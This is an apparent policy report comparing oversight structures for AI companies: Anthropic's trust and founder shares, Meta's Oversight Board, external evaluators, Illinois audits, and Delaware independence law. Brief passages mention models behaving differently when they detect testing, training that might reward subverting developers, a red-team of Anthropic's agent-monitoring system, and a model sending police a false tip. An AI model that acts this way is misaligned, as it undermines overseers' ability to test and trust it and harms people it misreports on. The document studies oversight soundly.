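The Class F share is new, and Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share lets the founders elect every director the trust does not elect, and selling more stock to the public cannot dilute their votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven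 founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in all. The founders together therefore own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company, but they would still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

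The chief executive may still control the votes on some of the shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable stockholders.

The founders' share protects the trust, because ordinary investors who dislike the trust's directors cannot win a general stockholder vote against the founders. But the founders also manage the company, so their share gives power to the people the trust is supposed to keep in check. In Delaware, both the board and the stockholders must normally approve a merger, so the trust's directors and the founders could each stop the other from selling Anthropic.

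The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it plans to list. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, and requires independent directors to handle executive pay and board nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. A trust meant to make the board more independent has thus allowed the company's president to help choose directors. The damage is limited as long as the trust, not that committee, decides who fills the trust's four seats.

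### Who can change or override the trust

Anthropic has never given the trustees the final say over their own powers. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees, as a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time because the company would gain experience with the trust and its technology would become more powerful.

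One critic thought the last route could make all the others irrelevant. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an online forum, argued that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had without knowing what vote would cancel it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported on the company's charter, which its author had obtained from the state of Delaware. The charter required a special level of stockholder approval, the "Transfer Approval Threshold", for changes to the trust's terms. The author remained concerned but was mildly reassured to find nothing worse.

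In the charter in force in early October 2026, however, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

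That changed on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so anyone can now read both. loops had also asked for a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trust elects directors. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing under that name. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so this gap may soon stop mattering.

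Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would help explain the Class E stock, which has no financial value and goes only to non-founder employees. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes it as voting on specified protections. The company has little reason to create such a class unless it wants the employees' consent to count separately from the founders'. How much protection this gives depends on the percentage needed, since persuading half of the employees is far easier than persuading nine in ten. The earlier charter had no override, so the trust agreement is the place to look for that percentage.

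If Mowshowitz is right, the main danger to the trust has changed since its early critics wrote. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but objected that a supermajority of investors could end it. Investors would now apparently need the founders' support as well, which helps the trust in a dispute with impatient shareholders but much less in a dispute with management.

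Employees are also an uncertain safeguard. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission and might defend the trust against founders who abandoned it. But employees often own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to exert pressure, while Anthropic's employees could have a vote. Rijo notes that Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they leave for a competitor, so a group that carried out a threat to join one would lose its formal say.

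Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust will no longer hold its share. According to KSL, the prospectus explains such provisions as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit. But the trustees, whose job is to replace directors who break those rules, would no longer be able to do so. OpenAI's Foundation has a different weakness, since its directors can choose to give up the special shares themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees may face a vote they cannot prevent.

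### The factors applied to the trust

The trust's people are more separate from Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation's are from OpenAI Group. In October, none of the four trustees sat on Anthropic's board or was one of its executives.

The trust looks weaker on staff and money. All four trustees have careers elsewhere, and there is no public sign of a team that works only for the trust. Its only known asset is a share that pays no dividends and that it could not usefully sell. The trust avoids the Foundation's financial conflict but apparently has no funds, so the trustees would need outside money, most likely from Anthropic, to hire a lawyer or commission their own tests of a model.

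Whether Anthropic's trust has its own premises hardly matters, because it consists of five people who meet from time to time. Who controls whom is clearer than at OpenAI, because the trust can dismiss most of the company's directors and the company cannot simply dismiss trustees. But if the founders and employees can together change the trust's terms, they also have some control over the trust.

A court would have little reason to treat the trust and Anthropic as one enterprise, because they have separate members and the trust's role is narrow. But this is no evidence that the trustees would ever act against the company's wishes.

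### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and those trustees or their successors have chosen every later one. Boards that elect their own members tend to pick people they agree with, and because the trustees consult Anthropic about candidates, the company can object before any names are public. One-year terms add to the problem, since a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within months without being dismissed.

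Anthropic chose the first trustees, but it is hard to see who else would have done so in 2023, when no public body supervised AI companies. Four of the original five have since left. Anthropic's executives may influence the choice of successors but do not vote on it, and a trustee who ran the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis does not need Anthropic's approval for his reputation. A fairer test of their independence would be whether the trustees have ever appointed someone management opposed, but that information is not public.

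The trustees' expertise is a separate worry. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The first group included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The October group had expertise in global health, national security, economics and physics. They are well qualified to judge whether a director is capable and honest, but less able to notice a badly designed safety test. The trust could make up for this by appointing safety researchers as directors, but Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan come from business and government.

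### Choosing directors without deciding on releases

The trust has no power over the release of a model, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can withhold its approval. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can give advice and elect directors. To stop a release they thought too dangerous, they would have to learn about it in time, persuade the directors they had elected, and replace any who refused.

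In 2023 Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and on the incentives of the company's leaders, and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions. They could, for example, make sure that leaders evaluated future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. The power to choose directors suits this role well. It also reaches further than a veto over releases, because the board appoints the chief executive and can refuse to fund a project long before there is anything to release. The board now also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, KSL reports, are Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust.

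But the directors make these decisions, not the trustees. The rule against holding a financial stake applies to the trustees, who choose the board, and a director can own shares unless some other rule forbids it. A director elected by the trustees may also listen to them carefully and still disagree without breaching any duty to them.

Overseers who own no shares still face commercial pressure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus put the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. Any responsible director has to think about how Anthropic will pay for them. Anthropic has also long argued that it can do effective safety research only if it builds frontier models, which requires commercial success. A trustee who accepts this has a reason to favour growth even without shares. OpenAI's mission-only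 duty has the same problem.

The founders' plans to give away their wealth create a less obvious link between trustees and the share price. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL mentions, 80% of the founders' shares would be worth roughly $120 billion. Much of that could go to charities and universities, where trustees often work. A trustee whose employer hoped for a donation would stand to gain from a high share price despite owning no equity. Nothing here suggests that any current trustee has acted on such a motive, but a strict version of this view would need a rule for such cases.

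Having no financial stake removes one reason for trustees to approve whatever the company wants, but it gives them no reason to refuse. Stockholders pay attention because their own money is at risk, while trustees who gain nothing either way may find it easiest to let the executives decide. Anthropic relies on the trustees' character and reputation to prevent this, which is reasonable, but the legal terms of the shares cannot guarantee either.

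### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews what the company removes from or leaves up on Facebook and Instagram. Its members also have no financial stake in the company, but its powers are almost the opposite of those of Anthropic's trust. It decides particular cases and has no say over who runs Meta.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust so that it cannot take back money it has already paid in if it dislikes a ruling. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to the trust, and in 2022 it announced another $150 million. The trust owns a separate company, which employs the board's staff and pays its members. The current trust agreement, dated December 2025, gives the trustees power to vote on that company's affairs, amend its operating agreement, hire help and pay expenses (Oversight Board, 2026). The board therefore has its own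 money and staff, which Anthropic's trust seems to lack, but it still depends on Meta for new contributions once the existing money runs out.

The board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless following them could break the law. In an amendment to the trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta and any other funder commit only that they "intend to follow" those rulings. This is weaker than a promise to follow them, because a company can change its mind. The reference to other funders leaves room for more platforms to join.

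The board can only advise on general policy. Meta has to respond publicly to its recommendations but may reject them, and Meta also decides which kinds of content and which services the board can consider. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to stop either change, though it could later criticise how hastily Meta had acted and continue ruling on individual posts under the new rules. Its funding is secure, but its real authority covers only a narrow set of questions that Meta selected.

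An AI company could combine the two designs. The trust's power to choose directors covers the whole business, but it works slowly and depends on what the trustees hear. A body like Meta's could rule on each release, with its own staff to examine the model and funding that the company could not withdraw. The cost would not be a serious obstacle, since the two sums Meta announced for its board total $280 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

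## The view that only bodies outside the company count: evaluators, institutes and standards bodies

People who hold the fourth view think a real check on a company has to come from an organisation that the company did not set up and cannot reorganise. When a company creates its own overseer, it defines the overseer's powers, picks its first members and decides what they will see, so it can make the overseer weak without breaking a promise to it. Meta, for example, decides which questions its Oversight Board may rule on, and people who hold this view expect something similar of every overseer that a company creates. More staff or a ban on shareholdings would help, but the company would still have designed the body.

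Supporters usually argue by analogy with other industries. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that most expertise in the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is inside the companies that build them. It argued that independent verification could become as normal as a financial audit, and that insurers need it before they can price catastrophic risks. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

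Tech Policy Press offers Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first one as an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and the system now covers cars and medical devices. Its industry origins make it an imperfect precedent for this view. But the association also insured the boilers it inspected, so a careless inspection could cost it money. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known AI evaluators, have no comparable financial reason to be strict.

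### How METR and Apollo Research are paid

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts access to the companies' models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that customers pay for.

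Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation.

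METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it relies on donors and on gifts from those companies. Apollo's contracts set out what each company pays it, but few companies build frontier models, so losing one as a customer could hurt. Experiments on other kinds of auditors suggest that who pays an auditor can matter, which favours METR's approach, although the experiments did not study gifts such as free tokens.

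Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that more time with the finished model would only partly solve the problem. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone would miss. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which arose too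 early in development for a test of the finished model to catch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside their systems. The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September set conditions for this. Under these conditions, which also cover ownership and pay, evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They should control what they write and be able to contact the company's board directly. The company may request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

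The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This may be its most useful condition, because a company that dropped one critical evaluator would still have to deal with the others.

Anthropic is using METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR will publish the results of its assessments. Accenture is the hardest of these to reconcile with the letter's rule against other significant business with AI companies. Large consultancies earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so their other contracts matter more than the evaluation fee.

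OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four of the company's claims, including one that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

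Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This falls short of the letter, and it matters because employees are often the only source for things nobody wrote down, such as why a manager overruled a warning. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, which limits the damage, since a published report listing several refusals would embarrass the company.

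METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He likes all four choices but concludes that the access falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to treat evaluators like employees. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase.

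There is some evidence that evaluators inside a company will publish unflattering results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. But Anthropic had agreed to the exercise and could fix the flaws, so publication probably did the company little harm. Publishing a finding that forced a company to delay a valuable model would be a much harder test.

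### Institutes run by companies and governments

Some organisations with neutral-sounding names belong to the companies. The Anthropic Institute is a research group within Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies, and its report on outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum (2025)) describes how member firms use them "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when outsiders should check their work. Both may do useful research, but neither can stop a company from doing anything, and supporters of this view would not count either as an overseer.

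Public institutes have a better claim to independence, because taxpayers fund them and no company can dismiss their staff. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, CAISI founded an international network of such bodies in November 2024. Both have relied largely on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models.

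A public institute also depends on its government, which may have its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with an AI company. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Such double roles raise much the same question as shared directors. According to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), the White House prefers that the industry police itself. CAISI might therefore get little political support in a dispute.

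Governments can still change their positions faster than companies can change their charters. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting such incidents and remedying the harm was "not optional". The president had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks earlier (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

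### The audits that Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

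The law defines independence mostly in financial terms. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit fee is an exception, but it may not depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained when the law was still a bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must be screened for conflicts of interest. These rules resemble Apollo's and would probably allow METR's approach too, unless a regulator decided that free tokens were a financial interest.

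The law improves on a voluntary arrangement because a developer cannot cancel its audits after a bad year and must give the auditor the material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so it may be able to look for a more lenient one after a harsh report. The audit is also narrow. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without judging whether the framework was any good.

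A voluntary version should start sooner. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Even a system of outside audits thus relies on people inside the company to act on the findings.

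### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tasks would include certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead without the government.

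This makes FINRA, the body's supposed model, a misleading comparison. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its livelihood, but nothing announced so far would prevent an AI company that left the Standards Authority from releasing its next model.

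Certification may be the new body's most important power. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety auditing is too new to have many. If the Standards Authority writes the standards and certifies the people who apply them, the companies' own body could shape what counts as an independent audit, even under state law. A strict certification scheme would still be better than none, since it could exclude incompetent auditors. Its value depends on whether a demanding auditor such as METR could be refused certification, and by whom.

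### Bak-Coleman's objection

All of the bodies above are separate from any one company, at least on paper. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that this is not enough. He starts from the letter's demand for "meaningfully independent" evaluators and asks whether the AI Evaluator Forum's own 12 member organisations qualify.

He traces three kinds of connection. First, wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long worried about AI. Second, people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who leads the forum member Guidelight, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and then worked for a philanthropic fund. Third, some people have roles at several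 evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same pattern with BP and Shell as the companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust the evaluator just because a charity stood between it and the oil companies. He expects evaluators to reply that particular donors have given away their shares or that particular employees have changed their views, but he considers this beside the point because his concern is whether the public can reasonably trust the structure.

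His evidence shows connections better than effects. He gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding, and he says he relied heavily on AI to map the links, so some may need correcting. Hedley is also an awkward example of industry influence, because he helped lead Not For Private Gain, one of the most persistent critics of OpenAI's restructuring. A former employee may also know better than anyone else which questions to ask.

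The oil comparison also overlooks the donors' motives. Many donors to AI safety give because they fear the technology, while an oil company's foundation would presumably like people to worry less about oil. Some White House officials distrust the same evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose warnings about AI many of these officials dismiss. If they are right about the bias, shared donors might make evaluators too alarmed rather than too lenient. That would be a serious fault, but it would not stop evaluators from reaching conclusions that an AI company dislikes.

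A donor who fears AI can also own shares in a company that builds it. METR bans donations from AI companies and their employees, but the ban does not appear to cover investors. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic.

The amounts could soon grow. The charity Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Only part of the new money would go to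 evaluators, but their budgets could shrink if AI share prices fell.

### The evaluators' replies

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and consider whether, if these were published in full, a reasonable person outside METR would "have materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman quotes this as the right standard but suggests that METR fails it.

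The test is stricter than the rules on pay, because it can cover marriages, friendships and former jobs. Its weakness is that METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think, and they probably know and trust the colleagues concerned. Disclosure partly corrects for this, since real outsiders can then judge for themselves. But METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) outlines a confidentiality policy that also covers information about METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, so some of the relevant facts may not be public.

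A case from September 2026 shows why the policy has to cover investigators' spouses. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano also founded the research centre where METR began. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a reasonable answer about the investigation, but METR agreed to assess OpenAI again in November, when Christiano was already on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). METR could keep the investigator off that work or disclose the marriage in its report. The marriage might not favour OpenAI, since a member of its safety committee has good reasons to want a harsh and accurate assessment.

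AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field is small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is largely true, and it limits what any policy can achieve. A rule against hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a badly designed test. Requiring former employees to sell their shares and wait a year or two before evaluating their old company would sacrifice much less expertise, but it would not address evaluators who hope to be hired by the company they are assessing. METR pays salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, which should weaken that temptation but increases the amount METR must raise from donors.

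### METR and the Standards Authority under the courts' factors

| Factor | METR | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Founding and governance | A nonprofit with its own board | Three of the companies it would set standards for; board not announced |
| Staff | Its own, some of them from AI companies | Not announced; founders have considered well-known figures as chief executive |
| Money | Donations, plus free tokens from the companies | Not announced; FINRA charges its members fees |
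| Premises and systems | Works inside companies' systems when they invite it | Not announced |
| Particular decisions | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope and publishes its findings | Enforcement powers not announced |

A court would almost certainly treat METR as separate from every AI company, because no company owns it, pays its staff or directs its work. The free tokens it receives come closest to a problem, because they are a gift and courts regard dealings on ordinary commercial terms as a sign of separateness. By this measure, Apollo's paid contracts look better than METR's refusal of payment.

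The Standards Authority would probably also pass the tests, which mostly compare two bodies at a time, usually a parent and its subsidiary. No single company would control a body founded by three rivals, and Google might even use it to restrain OpenAI. But all three would lose from a rule that slowed the whole industry, and a test for one dominant owner would not detect that common interest.

The same tests miss most of what worries Bak-Coleman. When an investor in an AI company gives money to a charity that funds an evaluator, the company and the evaluator have no financial dealings with each other. Labour law takes account of managers who transfer repeatedly between two companies, but not of a job that somebody hopes to get next year. Illinois's rule on financial interests would probably miss both the indirect funding and the hoped-for job.

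Companies influence evaluators most directly by controlling access to their models. The court in *Pearson* gave little weight to CompTech's dependence on GE Capital's loans. CompTech could ask another bank, whereas an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models cannot get them from anyone else. OpenAI could let an agreement with METR expire without making a threat or complaining about a report, and METR's staff know this when they write.

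Access is also the easiest of these channels for a legislature to close. Hashim and colleagues report that California's proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors inside AI companies. If the state appointed the monitors and guaranteed their access, a company could not end an inspection by declining to renew a contract. The monitors would probably still come from the same small group of experts, and some would have friends at the companies they inspected.

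## Whether one person can serve both the overseer and the company

Courts mostly ignore friendships, outside investments and old jobs when they decide whether two bodies are separate, but in company law they examine these ties closely when they decide whether a person is independent. That person is usually a director who has to decide something that affects a colleague or business partner. Nine people sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the Foundation's value as a check depends largely on whether those nine can judge the company harshly.

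### What makes a director independent

American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and they define independence largely by criteria that anyone with the records can check. At both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, a director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000, excluding board fees, in any twelve months of that period.

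Both exchanges also limit business between the company and a director's own firm. New York's limit on payments in either direction is 2% of the revenue of the director's firm or $1 million, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's is 5% of the revenue of whichever side receives the payment or $200,000, again whichever is greater.

Delaware judges ask more broadly whether anything would make it hard for this director to decide this matter on its merits. Courts normally defer to a board's decisions, but Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a plaintiff can end that deference by showing that most of the directors who approved a deal had an interest in it, or were not independent of someone who did. The company then has to show that the deal was entirely fair, which is a much harder test.

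The best-known case is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Stockholders accused four Oracle directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares before bad news became public. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. Neither depended on the accused for money, but three of the accused had ties to Stanford. One taught there and had once taught one of the investigators. Another was a large donor, and Ellison had given the university millions and was discussing giving far more. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to end the case on the professors' recommendation. He wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," meaning that a professor might find it painful to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of fraud even with nothing to gain by clearing them.

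The professors had to prove their own independence, and they left Strine with doubts, though he did not find them dishonest. The following year he ruled for the defendants on the merits, so the professors had probably been right. A director who fails this test may still reach the correct answer, but others have less reason to accept it unchecked.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court had to decide whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could fairly consider suing the chief executive, Paul Kruse. According to the complaint, Rankin owed his long career at Blue Bell to the Kruse family, which had also led a fundraising campaign that put his name on a building at a local college. He had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. The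 court thought suing Kruse was a very different matter and declined to treat Rankin as independent at that early stage of the case. Similarly, the model delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested are real evidence of independence, but asking for a delay may be much easier than cancelling a major product.

Ordinary friendship with someone usually doesn't prevent a director from being independent of them. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who moved in Martha Stewart's social circle could still consider suing her. It also wrote that a director's independence depends on whom the director must be independent from and for what purpose. When OpenAI announced its new structure, it called every Foundation director except Sam Altman independent, without specifying from whom or for what purpose.

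As a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, Shivon Zilis would probably have passed the exchanges' rules but failed Delaware's inquiry. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* covers her testimony. The nonprofit's board let her stay on after she disclosed that Elon Musk was the father of her children. Musk had left OpenAI years earlier and had no job there, so the exchanges' limits on jobs and payments would not have covered her tie to him. A Delaware judge would very likely have doubted her independence in any dispute with him.

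### The presumption Delaware added in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware moved its law closer to the exchanges' rules with Senate Bill 21. Many people saw the bill as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of incorporating elsewhere because of recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest or relationship. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, being chosen by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that a director is interested.

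Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court rejected two objections, that the legislature had unlawfully removed some of the Court of Chancery's powers and that it had cancelled claims people already had.

The first decision to apply the presumption, *Ayers v. Foley*, came in June. A stockholder challenged a one-time grant of shares to a company's founder and the pay that the outside directors had awarded themselves, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026). Someone who sues on a company's behalf must normally ask the board to sue first, unless the directors could not consider the request impartially. The court held that the presumption also applies when deciding whether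 the directors could do so. It considered the founder's grant and the directors' pay separately because the plaintiff had no specific evidence of an exchange of favours, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*. The presumption might well cover Oracle's two professors today, but it would not cover Rankin, because Blue Bell was privately held.

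The presumption doesn't yet protect anyone at OpenAI either, since none of its shares are listed. If OpenAI Group goes public, its directors will gain the protection once their own board finds that they meet the exchange's rules. The statute tests independence from a controlling stockholder as if that stockholder were the company. The exchanges don't list a seat on the controlling stockholder's board as a disqualifying relationship, so courts would probably presume that most of the shared directors are independent of the Foundation as well. The Foundation will still have no shares to list, so its own directors will remain subject to the older and broader inquiry.

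### Duties to two boards

A director who serves both bodies owes full loyalty to each, even if he has no investments or friends at the company. The main Delaware case on this is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, and they concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal paid $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that there is "no dilution" of a director's duty when he holds several directorships, and no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties.

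This is nearly the reverse of *Bestfoods*, in which the US Supreme Court presumed that shared directors act for whichever company they are serving at the time. But *Bestfoods* was about who should pay for pollution, whereas every extra dollar one company gained from the deal in *Weinberger* came from the other. The conflict between an overseer and a company it has to restrain is usually closer to the one in *Weinberger*.

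Delaware relaxes the rule for wholly owned subsidiaries, whose directors may run them for the parent's benefit. That exception doesn't apply to OpenAI, because the Foundation held only about a quarter of the Group at the restructuring and the Group's directors also owe duties to Microsoft and the other investors.

The restructuring agreements reduce the conflict on safety and security, where the directors of both bodies must consider only the mission. A shared director who votes on a model release should therefore apply the same standard in both roles. The two duties differ on other matters, such as whether the Foundation should give up its special voting shares, how many staff the Group must lend it, or whether it should sell stock when the Group wants to keep the price up.

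The *Weinberger* court said companies that share directors could avoid the conflict by negotiating through an independent body or by having the shared directors abstain totally from the matter. If the Foundation did either today, the decision would fall to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, its only directors without a seat on the Group's board.

### Altman's investments and recusals

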